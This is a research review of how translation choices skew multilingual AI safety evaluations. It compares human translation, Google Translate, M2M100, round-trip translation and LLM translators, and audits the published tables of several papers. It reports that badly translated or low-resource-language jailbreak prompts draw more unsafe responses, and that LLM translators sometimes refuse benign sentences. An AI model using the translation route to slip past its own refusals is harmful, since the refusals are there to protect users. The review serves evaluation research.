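A more specific problem is that Amazon Translate both produced the machine version of the prompts and translated the replies. It might choose a Bengali word that makes a harmful request harmless. The model would then answer the harmless request and repeat the word. If Amazon Translate turned that word back into the original English one, the judge would receive a reply that appears to discuss the harmful subject. With the human version, Amazon Translate translated only the replies.

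Research shows that similar errors do disappear in back-translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, cites earlier findings that a system translating back can recover the content of the source and make a wrong translation look correct. *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) describes an extreme case in which the first system copied a sentence without translating it and the round trip received a perfect score. In *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024), an experiment with Italian and a variety of Ladin, a small language of northern Italy, round trips gave worse results when a different system did the return translation.

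Those studies translated the same text out and back, whereas a chatbot's reply is new text that merely reuses some of the prompt's words. The effect is therefore probably weaker in MM-ART, where no one has measured it. If it exists there, it would tend to raise the machine version's unsafe rate. Some of the small excess in Italian, Arabic and Thai could then be an artifact, and the true shortfall in Bengali could be larger than the chart shows.

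Deng and colleagues argue that judging safety doesn't require a high-quality translation. GPT-4's labels matched those of human raters in their pilot, but the raters also worked from Google's English translations, so they could not have noticed anything those translations had lost. It would be better to have Bengali speakers label a sample of the original replies to each version of the prompts, which would give a separate error rate for each version.

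### From four languages to an all-machine system

Singhania and colleagues ran their main experiments in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Of the six non-English languages, MultiJail has human translations only for Arabic, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about the other five. The table gives the first-turn unsafe rates for MultiJail prompts in the main experiments, averaged over all six models.

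| Language | Unsafe rate | Difference from English | Compared with human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.9% | | |
| Spanish | 15.4% | −2.5 points | No |
| French | 17.0% | −0.9 points | No |
| German | 22.1% | +4.2 points | No |
| Arabic | 25.5% | +7.6 points | Yes |
| Hindi | 33.0% | +15.1 points | No |
| Japanese | 40.0% | +22.1 points | No |

The researchers' main finding is that models are less safe in the languages with non-Latin alphabets. A translator effect of five points would not overturn this finding for Hindi or Japanese, but it could easily change the ranking of English, Spanish, French and German, which are all within seven points of each other.

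It is less clear how well the five-point figure applies to the untested languages. Italian is a reasonable stand-in for Spanish and French. Hindi is related to Bengali, where machine translation seemed to lower the unsafe rate, so the Hindi figure might be too low. Japanese has no close relative among the four languages compared, and it has the highest unsafe rate in the table.

The five-turn results need more caution because they depend on all ten translations. A mistranslated reply can misdirect Mixtral's next prompt, while the English conversations involve no translation. Marx and Dunaiski found a much larger difference between human and automated prompting in longer conversations, although their human testers did more than translate.

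MM-ART is still a sensible way to find unsafe replies, and Singhania and colleagues are right that having people translate every conversation would be slow and expensive. Checking the opening prompts would cost far less. Translating the 178 prompts into the five untested languages would take 890 human translations, under a third of the number native speakers produced for MultiJail.

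## Good and poor machine translation of the same prompts

The two studies that used MultiJail prompts compared native speakers' translations with those from Google Translate and Amazon Translate, two large commercial engines. Unsafe rates differed by about one percentage point in one study and by under five in the other. These results may not hold for weaker engines, such as the open ones that researchers can run for free.

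Two 2026 studies help show whether worse machine translation raises or lowers the unsafe rate. One translated the same prompts with a small open engine and with Google Translate. The other used only Google Translate, and compared prompts translated once with prompts that were then translated back into English and out again. The probably worse version usually drew more unsafe responses, sometimes by 30 percentage points or more. It is less clear how many of those responses were really harmful.

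### A small open engine against Google Translate

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a filter meant to block harmful prompts in any language before they reach a chatbot. To measure how much it helped, they first counted unsafe responses without it, and those counts allow a comparison of two translation engines. They translated four English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, once with Google Translate and once with a small, 418-million-parameter version of M2M100, an open engine from Meta. They did not correct either engine's output.

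Two of the test sets, prompt-injection-safety and safe-guard-prompt-injection (Safe-Guard for short), consist mainly of familiar jailbreak templates and prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. The other two, JailbreakBench and Nvidia's Aegis, cover a wider range of harmful requests. JailbreakBench has 100 unsafe prompts, and the researchers drew 500 from each of the others. The target models were Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both small open models, and GPT-3.5-turbo.

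On prompt-injection-safety, Qwen gave unsafe responses to 2.8% of the English prompts. With Google's translations of the same prompts, the rate was 12.0% in Russian, 9.6% in Chinese and 7.2% in Arabic. With M2M100's translations, it was 42.8% in Russian, 21.2% in Chinese and 28.0% in Arabic. In Russian, Qwen gave 214 unsafe responses out of 500 with M2M100's translations and 60 with Google's.

### Which results are usable

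The full results are in the paper's appendix, and the tables there contain errors that rule out some of the comparisons.

The GPT-3.5 results are the worst affected. In Russian and Chinese, GPT-3.5's counts are identical for the two engines on all four test sets. Eight exact ties are not believable when Qwen's counts differ by up to 154. In Arabic, the M2M100 counts for GPT-3.5 (161, 136, 39 and 115) are the same as Llama's on every test set. No usable comparison remains for GPT-3.5, which is unfortunate because Deng and colleagues used it for MultiJail.

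Some of Llama's results match Qwen's. On JailbreakBench, the two models have the same counts for Google's translations in all three languages. On Aegis, five of Llama's seven counts are the same as Qwen's: those for the English prompts, all three Google translations, and M2M100's Chinese translation.

The repeated numbers probably belong to Qwen. One clue is that Llama's row for M2M100's Arabic on Aegis lists 60 unsafe responses with the filter on, the same as Qwen's row. But the rate beside it, 22.8%, fits a count of 91, which is the count in GPT-3.5's copy of the row. Somebody seems to have made Llama's table by typing over a copy of Qwen's and missed some cells.

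The JailbreakBench rates are also too low, because the researchers appear to have divided by 500 instead of 100. For example, they list Qwen's 41 unsafe responses to M2M100's Russian prompts as 8.2% instead of 41%. They used the right totals for the rates with the filter on. For the same Russian prompts, they list 18 unsafe responses as 42.9% of the prompts that got past the filter. This implies that 42 prompts got through, which matches the 58% that the researchers report elsewhere as caught by the filter.

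That leaves Qwen on all four test sets and Llama on the first two. The table gives the unsafe rates without the filter, with JailbreakBench recalculated over 100 prompts. Each pair lists the rate for M2M100 first and Google second.

| Test set and model | English | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety, Qwen | 2.8% | 42.8% / 12.0% | 21.2% / 9.6% | 28.0% / 7.2% |
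| prompt-injection-safety, Llama | 9.0% | 26.2% / 7.6% | 23.8% / 13.4% | 32.2% / 18.0% |
| Safe-Guard, Qwen | 7.6% | 18.8% / 9.8% | 14.6% / 8.2% | 14.0% / 7.4% |
| Safe-Guard, Llama | 15.0% | 21.2% / 13.8% | 22.8% / 15.4% | 27.2% / 10.6% |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen | 6.0% | 41.0% / 24.0% | 28.0% / 16.0% | 37.0% / 17.0% |
| Aegis, Qwen | 9.2% | 23.8% / 13.2% | 21.4% / 8.8% | 13.8% / 14.8% |

M2M100's translations drew more unsafe responses in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by between 6 and 31 points. The average difference over all 18 is 12.8 points.

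The exception is Arabic on Aegis, where Qwen gave 69 unsafe responses to M2M100's translations and 74 to Google's. A difference of five prompts is well within chance. The exception also depends on the 74, which is one of the repeated numbers. If the 74 belonged to Llama, it would be compared with Llama's M2M100 count of 115, and the exception would disappear.

### The gaps are too large for chance

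Alanova and colleagues don't report paired verdicts, but the unsafe counts alone are enough to show that gaps this large are statistically significant. The number of discordant pairs is highest when no prompt was unsafe in both translations, in which case it equals the sum of the two counts. For Qwen in Russian on prompt-injection-safety, that gives at most 214 + 60 = 274 discordant pairs, so McNemar's z is at least 154/√274, or 9.3.

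The same calculation gives a z above 1.96 for 16 of the 18 comparisons. The other two are the Arabic exception and Qwen's Chinese result on JailbreakBench, where the minimum z is 1.8.

The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, which is doubtful for the two injection sets. Many of their prompts follow similar templates, so one badly translated stock phrase could change the verdict on dozens of them. Even if the 500 prompts were worth only 125 independent ones, the z-score for the Russian result would be above 4. Llama's smaller gaps on Safe-Guard are less certain.

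Testers could reach very different conclusions about how well safety training carries over to other languages, depending on which of these engines they used. On prompt-injection-safety, Qwen's average unsafe rate over the three languages was 7 points above its English rate with Google and 28 points above it with M2M100, so about three-quarters of the M2M100 gap came from the choice of engine. On Safe-Guard, Llama's unsafe rate was 15.0% in English, and it averaged 13.3% with Google's translations and 23.7% with M2M100's.

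Both usable target models are small, with three and four billion parameters. A larger model might recognize a harmful request more reliably despite clumsy wording, or it might understand garbled requests that a small one can't. The GPT-3.5 results could have shown whether the effect extends beyond small open models.

### Were M2M100's translations really worse?

The comparison shows that the translation engine affects the unsafe rate, but not whether translation quality is the reason. Alanova and colleagues published no quality scores and had no bilingual readers check the prompts. A model with 418 million parameters very likely translates less well than Google's service, but its errors could be of many kinds.

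Their filter provides some indirect evidence. It represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers and compares that list with those of 13,811 English attack prompts. With one threshold for all versions, the filter recognized 98% of the English attacks in prompt-injection-safety. Its results on the translations were lower for M2M100 in every language.

| Language | Attacks recognized, M2M100 | Attacks recognized, Google |
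|---|---|---|
| Russian | 82% | 91% |
| Chinese | 78% | 89% |
| Arabic | 70% | 83% |

M2M100's translations were evidently further from the English than Google's. But the filter also flagged fewer of M2M100's harmless prompts (44% in Russian, against 55% of Google's), so this doesn't show that the translations had lost harmful content in particular.

The amount of drift does not match the unsafe rates either. On this measure, M2M100 fell furthest behind Google in Arabic, but the unsafe rate rose most in Russian for both Qwen and Llama. With only three languages, this is weak evidence against a simple link between translation quality and safety, but it suggests that the kind of error matters as well as the amount.

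### What counted as an unsafe response

A bigger uncertainty is how Alanova and colleagues scored the responses. They define the attack success rate as the share of unsafe prompts that lead to harmful output, but they don't name a judge, say whether a person or a model did the labeling, or mention a category for invalid responses.

If their judge checked for actual help with the harmful request, M2M100's translations made the models more dangerous. If it checked only for the absence of a refusal, it would count a confused answer to a garbled prompt as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that some common scorers make this mistake with replies that only translate the request back into English.

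Non-answers could explain the whole gap only if they made up a large share of the unsafe responses. For Qwen's Russian result on prompt-injection-safety, 154 of the 214 unsafe responses to M2M100's prompts (72%) would have to be non-answers, assuming that none of the 60 unsafe responses to Google's prompts were. On Safe-Guard, 45 of 94 (48%) would have to be. Shares that high are possible if the scorer is lenient and the prompts are badly garbled. A Russian speaker could estimate the share on prompt-injection-safety to within about 12 percentage points by reading 50 of the 214 responses, chosen at random.

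### One engine, used once or repeatedly

*Minionese*, by Ifebi and colleagues, uses Google Translate throughout and varies how many times each prompt goes through it. Ordinary translation puts the English prompt into the target language once. The round-trip condition then translates the result back into English and into the target language again. The paper calls this condition translationese, the linguistic term for the distinctive style of translated text.

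The source prompts were 385 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English list. The researchers sent them to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages, including English, and sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of available training data. They set the temperature to 0, so little of the difference should come from random variation between runs.

Unsafe rates were higher in the tiers with less data in both conditions. With ordinary translation, Llama's average rose from about 8% in Tier 1 to more than 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The researchers don't give tier averages for the round-trip condition, but they chart its rates by language and state two of them in the text.

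| Tier | Languages | Ordinary translation | Round-trip translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | Llama average about 8% | No average stated |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | Korean on Aya 14% | Korean on Aya 51% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | Hindi on Llama 15% | Hindi on Llama 48% |
| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Averages of almost 80% (Llama), about 55% (Qwen) and about 35% (Aya) | No average stated |

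The Korean and Hindi gaps of 37 and 33 points are as large as any between M2M100 and Google. They are also the largest the researchers found among 17 languages and three models, so a typical gap must be smaller. Ifebi and colleagues say that round trips consistently raised the rate in languages with a moderate amount of data. In their conclusion, they leave out that restriction and say that round trips consistently amplify the effect of ordinary translation.

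The restriction matters because we can learn little from the lowest tier. With ordinary translations into three of its five languages, Llama already gave responses the researchers count as unsafe at least 97% of the time, so worse translations could not have raised those rates much.

It is also unclear whether a round trip makes a translation worse. In the paper's one worked example, in French, the extra steps changed a preposition in the English and removed a small word from the French. The more important difference was already present after the first step, when the ordinary version used the same French word for two different English words and the round-trip version used a different one for each. The round-trip prompt was therefore the more accurate of the two in this example, and the two conditions didn't start from the same translation.

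Ifebi and colleagues introduce the round trip as a way to add drift in meaning and the statistical traces of machine translation. But they later suggest that it leads to higher rates because it makes the phrasing more natural, which weakens the model's detection of harm. Either could be true of a given language, but they measured neither accuracy nor naturalness. A native speaker could rate 50 Korean prompts in both versions in an afternoon, which would show which explanation to pursue.

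Their scoring counts any coherent response that isn't a refusal as a success, which leaves the same doubt as in the M2M100 comparison. WildGuard, a safety classifier, identified refusals from NLLB's back-translations of the responses. The coherence check covered the response's language, whether its characters were valid, and whether it had at least 20 of them. It did not test whether the response was relevant to the request, so a fluent answer to a misunderstood prompt would pass.

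### M-ALERT used several engines but doesn't compare them

*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, a dataset with about 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The original version used OPUS-MT, a family of open engines, for all translations. For a revised version in 2025, the researchers produced candidates with OPUS-MT, Google Translate and TowerInstruct, a language model specialized for translation. They used Google's candidate 67% of the time, TowerInstruct's 21% and OPUS-MT's 12%.

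Safety rates are not broken down by engine. Such rates wouldn't be comparable anyway, because each engine would have a different set of prompts. Google's set, for instance, might include more of the long or slangy prompts that OPUS-MT translated badly. Measuring the engine's effect would require sending all three candidate translations of each prompt to the same model.

The original version does show how a weak translation can make a model look safer. Experts judged 93% of a sample of OPUS-MT's translations correct. In one failure, the Italian and French translations dropped the prompt's opening insult and kept only the question after it. An answer to that question alone gives much less reason to rate the model unsafe.

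Some models looked safer in translation. Llama-3.1-8B's responses were unsafe 2.8% of the time in English and between 0.6% and 1.2% in the other four languages. Friedrich and colleagues checked examples by hand and concluded that differences in safety behavior between languages explain most such gaps. Insults lost in translation would also lower the unsafe rates, but it is hard to say how much they contributed without a second translation of the same prompts.

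### Why would a poor translation draw more unsafe responses?

Perhaps the model understands the request, but the odd wording doesn't trigger a refusal. To look for evidence of this, Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell harmful prompts from matched harmless ones using only a model's internal activity. In Tiers 1 to 3, the probes scored at least 0.85 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, even in languages where the models often failed to refuse. The models therefore carried information that a prompt was harmful without acting on it. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) argues the same about requests written in an unusual script, and cites a similar finding for translation into low-resource languages.

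This is good evidence that a model can recognize a harmful prompt and still fail to refuse it. It is weaker evidence about translation quality, because the published probe charts cover only ordinary translation. Nobody has shown that round-trip translation, or a switch to M2M100, leaves recognition intact while weakening refusal. The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They did not alter the model's internal activity to see whether refusals returned.

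In Yoruba and Zulu, by contrast, the probes' scores fell close to 0.5 in the models' later layers. Llama's unsafe rates in those languages were 100% and 97%. A model that can't tell a harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart has probably not understood either one, so it can't give much harmful help. Many of the responses counted as unsafe in these two languages may be irrelevant answers that weren't refusals.

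That points to the second explanation, in which poor translation raises the measured rate without making the model more harmful. It fits everything known about the scoring in *Minionese*, and nothing in Alanova and colleagues' description rules it out. However, M2M100's Arabic did not raise the rate on Aegis, which is slight evidence against this as the full explanation, because garbling alone should have raised that rate too.

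Translation can also change what a prompt asks for. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built the translated test set CompositeHarm, report that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. A model will usually answer a request that has lost its harm. A scorer that looks for refusals then counts the answer as a successful attack, while one that looks for harmful content counts it as safe. The same mistranslation can therefore raise the unsafe rate in one study and lower it in another. An engine's effect could also depend on the mix of requests, which might be why it varied so much between the four test sets.

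The scoring could also help explain why Marx and Dunaiski found the opposite pattern, with worse translations into isiXhosa and isiZulu drawing fewer harmful replies. Another possible explanation is how much the translation damaged the prompts. Russian, Chinese and Arabic have plenty of text on the web, and M2M100's errors may have left most requests recognizable, if oddly put. A barely intelligible prompt gives a model nothing harmful to help with. The unsafe rate might then rise with slight damage and fall again once the meaning is lost. No study has tested this directly.

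A test would need translations of the same prompts into one language at several levels of quality. Larger and smaller versions of a single engine, such as M2M100 or NLLB, could supply them. Native speakers would rate each translation for meaning and fluency, and a single judge would label every response, separating irrelevant answers from harmful ones. According to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), Shen and colleagues have already done something similar by reporting how many responses are relevant and then what share of those are harmful. If poor wording helps prompts avoid refusal, the number of relevant, harmful responses should rise as the translation gets slightly worse. If the higher unsafe rate comes from the scoring, only the number of irrelevant responses should rise.

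The M2M100 comparison gives another reason to doubt that the 9.3% unsafe rate in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* is a lower bound. The prompts in that experiment were translated by NLLB, an open engine like M2M100, and M2M100's translations produced a higher unsafe rate than Google's in 17 of the 18 usable comparisons.

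## Language models as translators of harmful prompts

Translation engines usually translate a harmful request like any other text. An LLM translator, with its own safety training, may refuse to translate it, soften the wording, or answer it in the target language.

No published study appears to compare unsafe rates for the same harmful prompts translated by an LLM and by either people or a translation engine. Deng et al. and Singhania et al. measured small gaps in unsafe rates between translations by native speakers and by engines, but we can't assume the gaps are also small for LLM translations. Most of the available evidence covers how often LLMs fail to return a translation and how well their translations keep a prompt's meaning.

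### Refusals vary with the language

LLMs sometimes refuse to translate even ordinary text. *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2 on translating 997 general-purpose sentences in all 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 of the roughly 19,900 translations (0.55%) and PaLM-2 for 23 (0.12%), while Google Translate skipped none. The researchers read all the skipped sentences and found that each touched on a subject such as drugs, explosives or sexual content. A list made up entirely of harmful requests could draw far more refusals.

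Whether the content filter blocked a sentence also depended on the target language. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated correctly into Polish, but a request for the Czech version triggered the filter. If this happens with test prompts, the Polish and Czech unsafe rates will be based on slightly different sets of prompts. Testers can avoid this by comparing languages only on the prompts that exist in all of them.

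Empty responses are easy to count, but many refusals are written as text, and software can mistake a translation for a refusal. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxic posts translated into English, people checked the outputs that an automatic detector had flagged as refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. All the flagged outputs in the Thai and German samples were real refusals, but only 40% of those in the Levantine Arabic sample were. Further training on translation examples lowered the model's refusal rate, but it could make toxic posts in low-resource languages harder to identify from the translations.

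Another solution is to send harmful text to a conventional translation engine. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to translate training data into Hindi. Because LLMs often refuse to translate unsafe content, the team first used a safety classifier to identify the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, and translated those with Google Cloud Translation.

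This makes sense for training data, but it would cause problems in a test set. Many safety tests compare how often a model refuses harmful prompts with how often it refuses harmless ones that look similar. If a machine translation engine translated the harmful prompts and an LLM translated the harmless ones, part of the difference in refusal rates could come from the translators.

### Five LLM translators on 70 Thai items

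Al Sahili and colleagues provide the most detailed record of LLM translators failing on safety prompts. Before translating their seven test sets into 11 languages, they ran a pilot in Thai with ten items from each set. They tried five models with three instructions, which emphasized format, the meaning of the test item, or fluency. The 15 combinations produced 1,050 attempted translations.

The table shows how many of the 70 outputs were valid in each combination. An output counted as valid if it had the right format, kept the structure of conversations and the numbers in mathematical problems, and didn't look like a refusal, even if the translation was bad.

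| Translator | Format emphasized | Meaning emphasized | Fluency emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 68 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 65 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65 | 59 | 66 |

In total, 47 of the 1,050 outputs (4.5%) were invalid. When the instruction emphasized meaning, GPT-4o produced five invalid outputs and GPT-5-mini produced two. Some of GPT-4o's looked like refusals, but Al Sahili and colleagues don't say how many. Neither of GPT-5-mini's did. The researchers chose GPT-5-mini with this instruction for the full collection because it would cost about $97, compared with $145 for GPT-5.1.

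The pilot was too small to show that GPT-5-mini rarely refuses. Twenty of the 70 items were mathematical problems, which give a model no reason to refuse. If the true refusal rate on the other 50 were 6%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no refusals. Some of those 50 items were also harmless, so the rate for harmful prompts could be even higher. Refusals can also depend on the target language, so seeing none in Thai is weak evidence about the other ten languages.

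### Were the 978 failures refusals?

The 978 translations that failed the first checks in the full run came from WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and chatbots, and WildJailbreak, which mixes adversarial and harmless prompts. These failures should not all be counted as refusals.

A WildChat translation counted as a failure if even one message was missing. All four translations that still failed after the repairs, three in Bengali and one in Polish, had missing messages. Al Sahili and colleagues don't say how many of the 978 were refusals.

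Al Sahili and colleagues sent the original English of each failed item to GPT-4o with stricter instructions. On its first pass, GPT-4o fixed 392 items and failed on the other 586 (60%), although in the pilot it had produced valid output for at least 65 of 70 items in every combination. Something about the failed items themselves, such as their length or content, probably made them hard to translate. If most of the original failures had been random formatting slips, a second model should have fixed nearly all of them.

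WildJailbreak's labels could help separate refusals from formatting errors. Its harmful and harmless prompts use the same format, so formatting errors should affect both groups about equally, at least among prompts of similar length. If the harmful prompts fail more often, the difference between the two failure rates would be a reasonable estimate of the refusal rate.

Because of the repairs, the two finished sets also have more than one translator. GPT-5-mini produced most of the translations, GPT-4o produced 392, and the records of the later repairs are incomplete. The repaired items are the difficult ones, so comparing easy and difficult prompts would also mean comparing translators. Recording which model translated each item would let other researchers check for this.

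### How missing prompts change the unsafe rate

In a hypothetical test, the target model would give unsafe responses to 30 of 300 source prompts if all of them were translated, so the true unsafe rate is 10%. Suppose an LLM translator refuses to translate 30 of the prompts, including nine that would have drawn unsafe responses. The reported rate then depends on how the tester handles the refusals.

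| Treatment of the 30 refused prompts | Unsafe responses | Prompts counted | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another translator supplies equivalent versions | 30 | 300 | 10.0% |
| The tester drops them | 21 | 270 | 7.8% |
| The refusals go to the target model as if they were prompts | 21 | 300 | 7.0% |

The second row is the usual case. The rate falls by 2.2 percentage points even though the target model and the wording of the other 270 prompts are unchanged. The third row can occur when nobody checks the translator's output. The target model then receives the translator's apology instead of the prompt, and its harmless reply is judged safe.

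In general, if U of N prompts would draw unsafe responses, and m prompts are missing, u of them among the unsafe ones, then:

reported rate = (U − u) / (N − m)

The reported rate is too low if the missing prompts would have had a higher unsafe rate than the full list. In the example, the missing prompts would have had an unsafe rate of 30%, compared with 10% for all 300 prompts.

The translator's refusals could also raise the target model's reported unsafe rate. The two models may have similar safety training, in which case both will tend to refuse the most blatant requests, and the translator will drop prompts that the target would have refused anyway. If only one of the 30 missing prompts would have drawn an unsafe response, the reported rate would be 29 out of 270, or 10.7%. Nobody seems to have measured how much the two models' refusals overlap.

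If 30 of 300 prompts are missing and the other 270 draw 21 unsafe responses, a tester can still work out the limits of the unsafe rate for the full set. The rate is 7% if none of the missing prompts would have drawn an unsafe response and 17% if all of them would have. The width of this range always equals the share of prompts that are missing, in this case 10%. For Al Sahili and colleagues' two sets, the range would have been 14 points wide before the repairs and is now less than a tenth of a point wide.

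A fair report would compare translators only on the prompts that both translated. If native speakers had translated all 300 prompts and the LLM only 270, a tester might compare the 10% unsafe rate for the human translations with the LLM's 7.8% and report a translator effect of −2.2 points, even though the rates could be identical on the 270 shared prompts. The report would give the unsafe rate for the human versions of the other 30 separately.

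Quality filters can remove far more prompts than refusals do. Paul and colleagues kept only translations that another LLM gave full marks, which cut one set of LLM-translated training data from 200,000 samples to 100,000. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, had GPT-4o-mini translate prompts for training a safety filter, then asked the same model whether each translation was safe and discarded those where the answer didn't match the original label.

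A filter like the one in *MrGuard* would bias a test set toward clear-cut requests. When Al Sahili and colleagues used the language model Gemma-3-12B to label English prompts as harmful or harmless, its labels differed from the originals for 11.3% of the prompts. A filter based on those labels would discard about one prompt in nine even if every translation were perfect, and most of those discarded would probably be borderline.

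### Softened prompts are harder to count

A translation that softens a harmful prompt does not show up as missing data. Al Sahili and colleagues checked for changes in meaning using several methods, which gave widely different results.

| Check | Result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifies the language of each translation | 1.2% still in English | Any change of meaning in translated text |
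| Gemma compares each translation with its source | 99.6% keep the meaning, and 0.3% of safety and conversation items are softened | Subtle changes, and prompts left in English |
| Gemma labels source and translation separately | 6.7% of prompts labeled harmful in English become harmless | Milder prompts that are still harmful |
| NLLB translates up to 100 items per set and language back into English | Average similarity to the source between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 | Changes in tone |

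The judge behind the 99.6% figure was probably lenient, as Al Sahili and colleagues acknowledge, and it checked only whether translations kept the intended meaning. In XSTest, a set of short prompts that tests whether models refuse too much, 179 of the 4,950 translations (3.6%) were still in English. Yet Gemma rated 99.7% of XSTest translations as keeping the intended meaning. If the check included the English copies, as the description suggests, Gemma must have passed at least nine out of ten of them. This isn't exactly an error, because an untranslated prompt keeps its meaning, but it shows that checking meaning alone isn't enough.

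This check is better evidence against hidden refusals than a format check, which an apology or an answer written in Thai could pass if it appeared in the right field. Even a lenient judge should flag an apology as different in meaning from the original request. Since Gemma flagged only 0.4% of the translations, few such apologies or answers could have remained in the finished collection.

The 6.7% figure comes from a stricter test, because Gemma labeled each version without seeing the other, but it also includes Gemma's inconsistency. Gemma's labels matched the original ones for 88.7% of the English prompts and 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations, depending on the language, an average drop of only about two points. Real changes from harmful to harmless are therefore probably much rarer than 6.7%, though errors in opposite directions could hide some of them.

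Source prompts and their translations received the same label 99.2% of the time for StrongREJECT, whose requests are plainly harmful, and about 90% of the time for XSTest and JBB-Behaviors, which deliberately include borderline cases. GPT-5-mini seems to have rarely turned a plainly harmful request into a harmless one. A request could still become milder while remaining harmful, and a binary label wouldn't show the change.

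Some of the differences between languages in the same study are too large for softening to explain easily. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish, a drop of 28 points. Across all the safety sets, Gemma labeled 7.1% of the prompts it had labeled harmful in English as harmless in Turkish. Even if all those changes were real and each turned a refusal into an answer, they would account for only a quarter of the drop, unless they were concentrated in XSTest's unsafe prompts.

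A baseline would make the 6.7% easier to interpret. Gemma could label MultiJail's English prompts and their translations by native speakers in the same way. If 6% of labels also changed there, most of the changes with GPT-5-mini would look like ordinary judge error, but if only 2% did, softening by the LLM would be a more serious concern.

Al Sahili and colleagues have also designed a check by bilingual readers but haven't finished it. It covers translations of 15 source items into each of the 11 languages, 165 in all. Five of the 15 items are math problems, and none come from WildChat or WildJailbreak, where translation problems had been documented. If readers found no errors among the ten safety items in a language, the true error rate there could still be as high as 26%. The check could therefore reveal a serious problem, but it couldn't rule out that the translators occasionally soften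 prompts.

### Native speakers' ratings of GPT-4o

In a related study, *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) examined whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. They used GPT-4o to translate 300 prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Native speakers of Korean and Chinese then rated 50 translations each on scales from 1 to 5.

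| Language | Keeps the meaning | Reads naturally | Automatic quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 4.76 | 4.38 | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 4.78 | 4.32 | 0.77 |

The translations scored well. None received a 1 on either scale, and 82% received full marks for meaning. Scores for naturalness were lower, which fits the earlier suggestion that a translation can be accurate but slightly odd.

However, all the prompts in this study were harmless. They came from test sets of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. GPT-4o had much less reason to refuse or soften them than a real request for help with a crime. The ratings therefore support its general ability to translate into Korean and Chinese, but they aren't evidence about how it handles harmful prompts.

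The table also gives a reason to be careful with automatic scores. CometKiwi, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, scored Chinese clearly lower than Korean, although native speakers gave the two languages nearly equal marks for meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues used a version of the same tool. Bengali had their highest average score, but also one of the highest shares of prompts whose label changed from harmful to harmless, at 8.5%. They warn that these scores aren't calibrated across languages, and so use them only to rank items within a language.

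### The nearest things to a direct comparison

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to extend safety behavior to languages outside the safety training data. An appendix table looks like the missing comparison. It reports Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate on MultiJail as 1.7% with GPT-4o as the translator, 1.4% with NLLB and 1.9% with Google Translate.

But the translators in that table translated the training data. Yang and colleagues trained the model three times, once on each translator's version, and tested each resulting model on the same MultiJail prompts. The close agreement between the results suggests that the training method doesn't depend on GPT-4o's translations, but it can't show whether GPT-4o's version of a test prompt would draw more unsafe responses than Google's.

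The experiment is limited even as a comparison of training data. The training languages were English, Chinese and Korean, so the translators only had to handle two languages, both with plenty of data. All three unsafe rates were also close to zero, which left little room for a difference. The published rates suggest a sample of about 100 prompts per language, so the highest and lowest averages differ by about five responses in 1,000.

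The same study contains a more interesting comparison that Yang and colleagues don't discuss. Before the new training, they tested each model on MultiJail, which has human translations, and on HarmBench, another English list of harmful requests. They seem to have translated HarmBench with GPT-4o, like their other safety data. The table gives the unsafe rates in English and the average for the same nine other languages.

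| Model | Prompt set | English | Nine other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail, native speakers | 13% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench, apparently GPT-4o | 11% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MultiJail, native speakers | 4% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench, apparently GPT-4o | 9% | 26.9% |

Llama's unsafe rate rose by 9 points outside English with the human translations and by 19 points with the LLM translations. Qwen's rose by 9 and 18 points, respectively. The LLM translator might account for the extra ten points or so.

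HarmBench and MultiJail contain different requests, which may explain the pattern. HarmBench may have more requests that a model identifies as harmful in English but not in Swahili or Bengali, and those would cause a larger rise in the unsafe rate whoever translated them. The models may also have seen MultiJail in training, as with the Amazon Translate comparison. The pattern justifies a controlled comparison, but it isn't enough to estimate the translator's effect.

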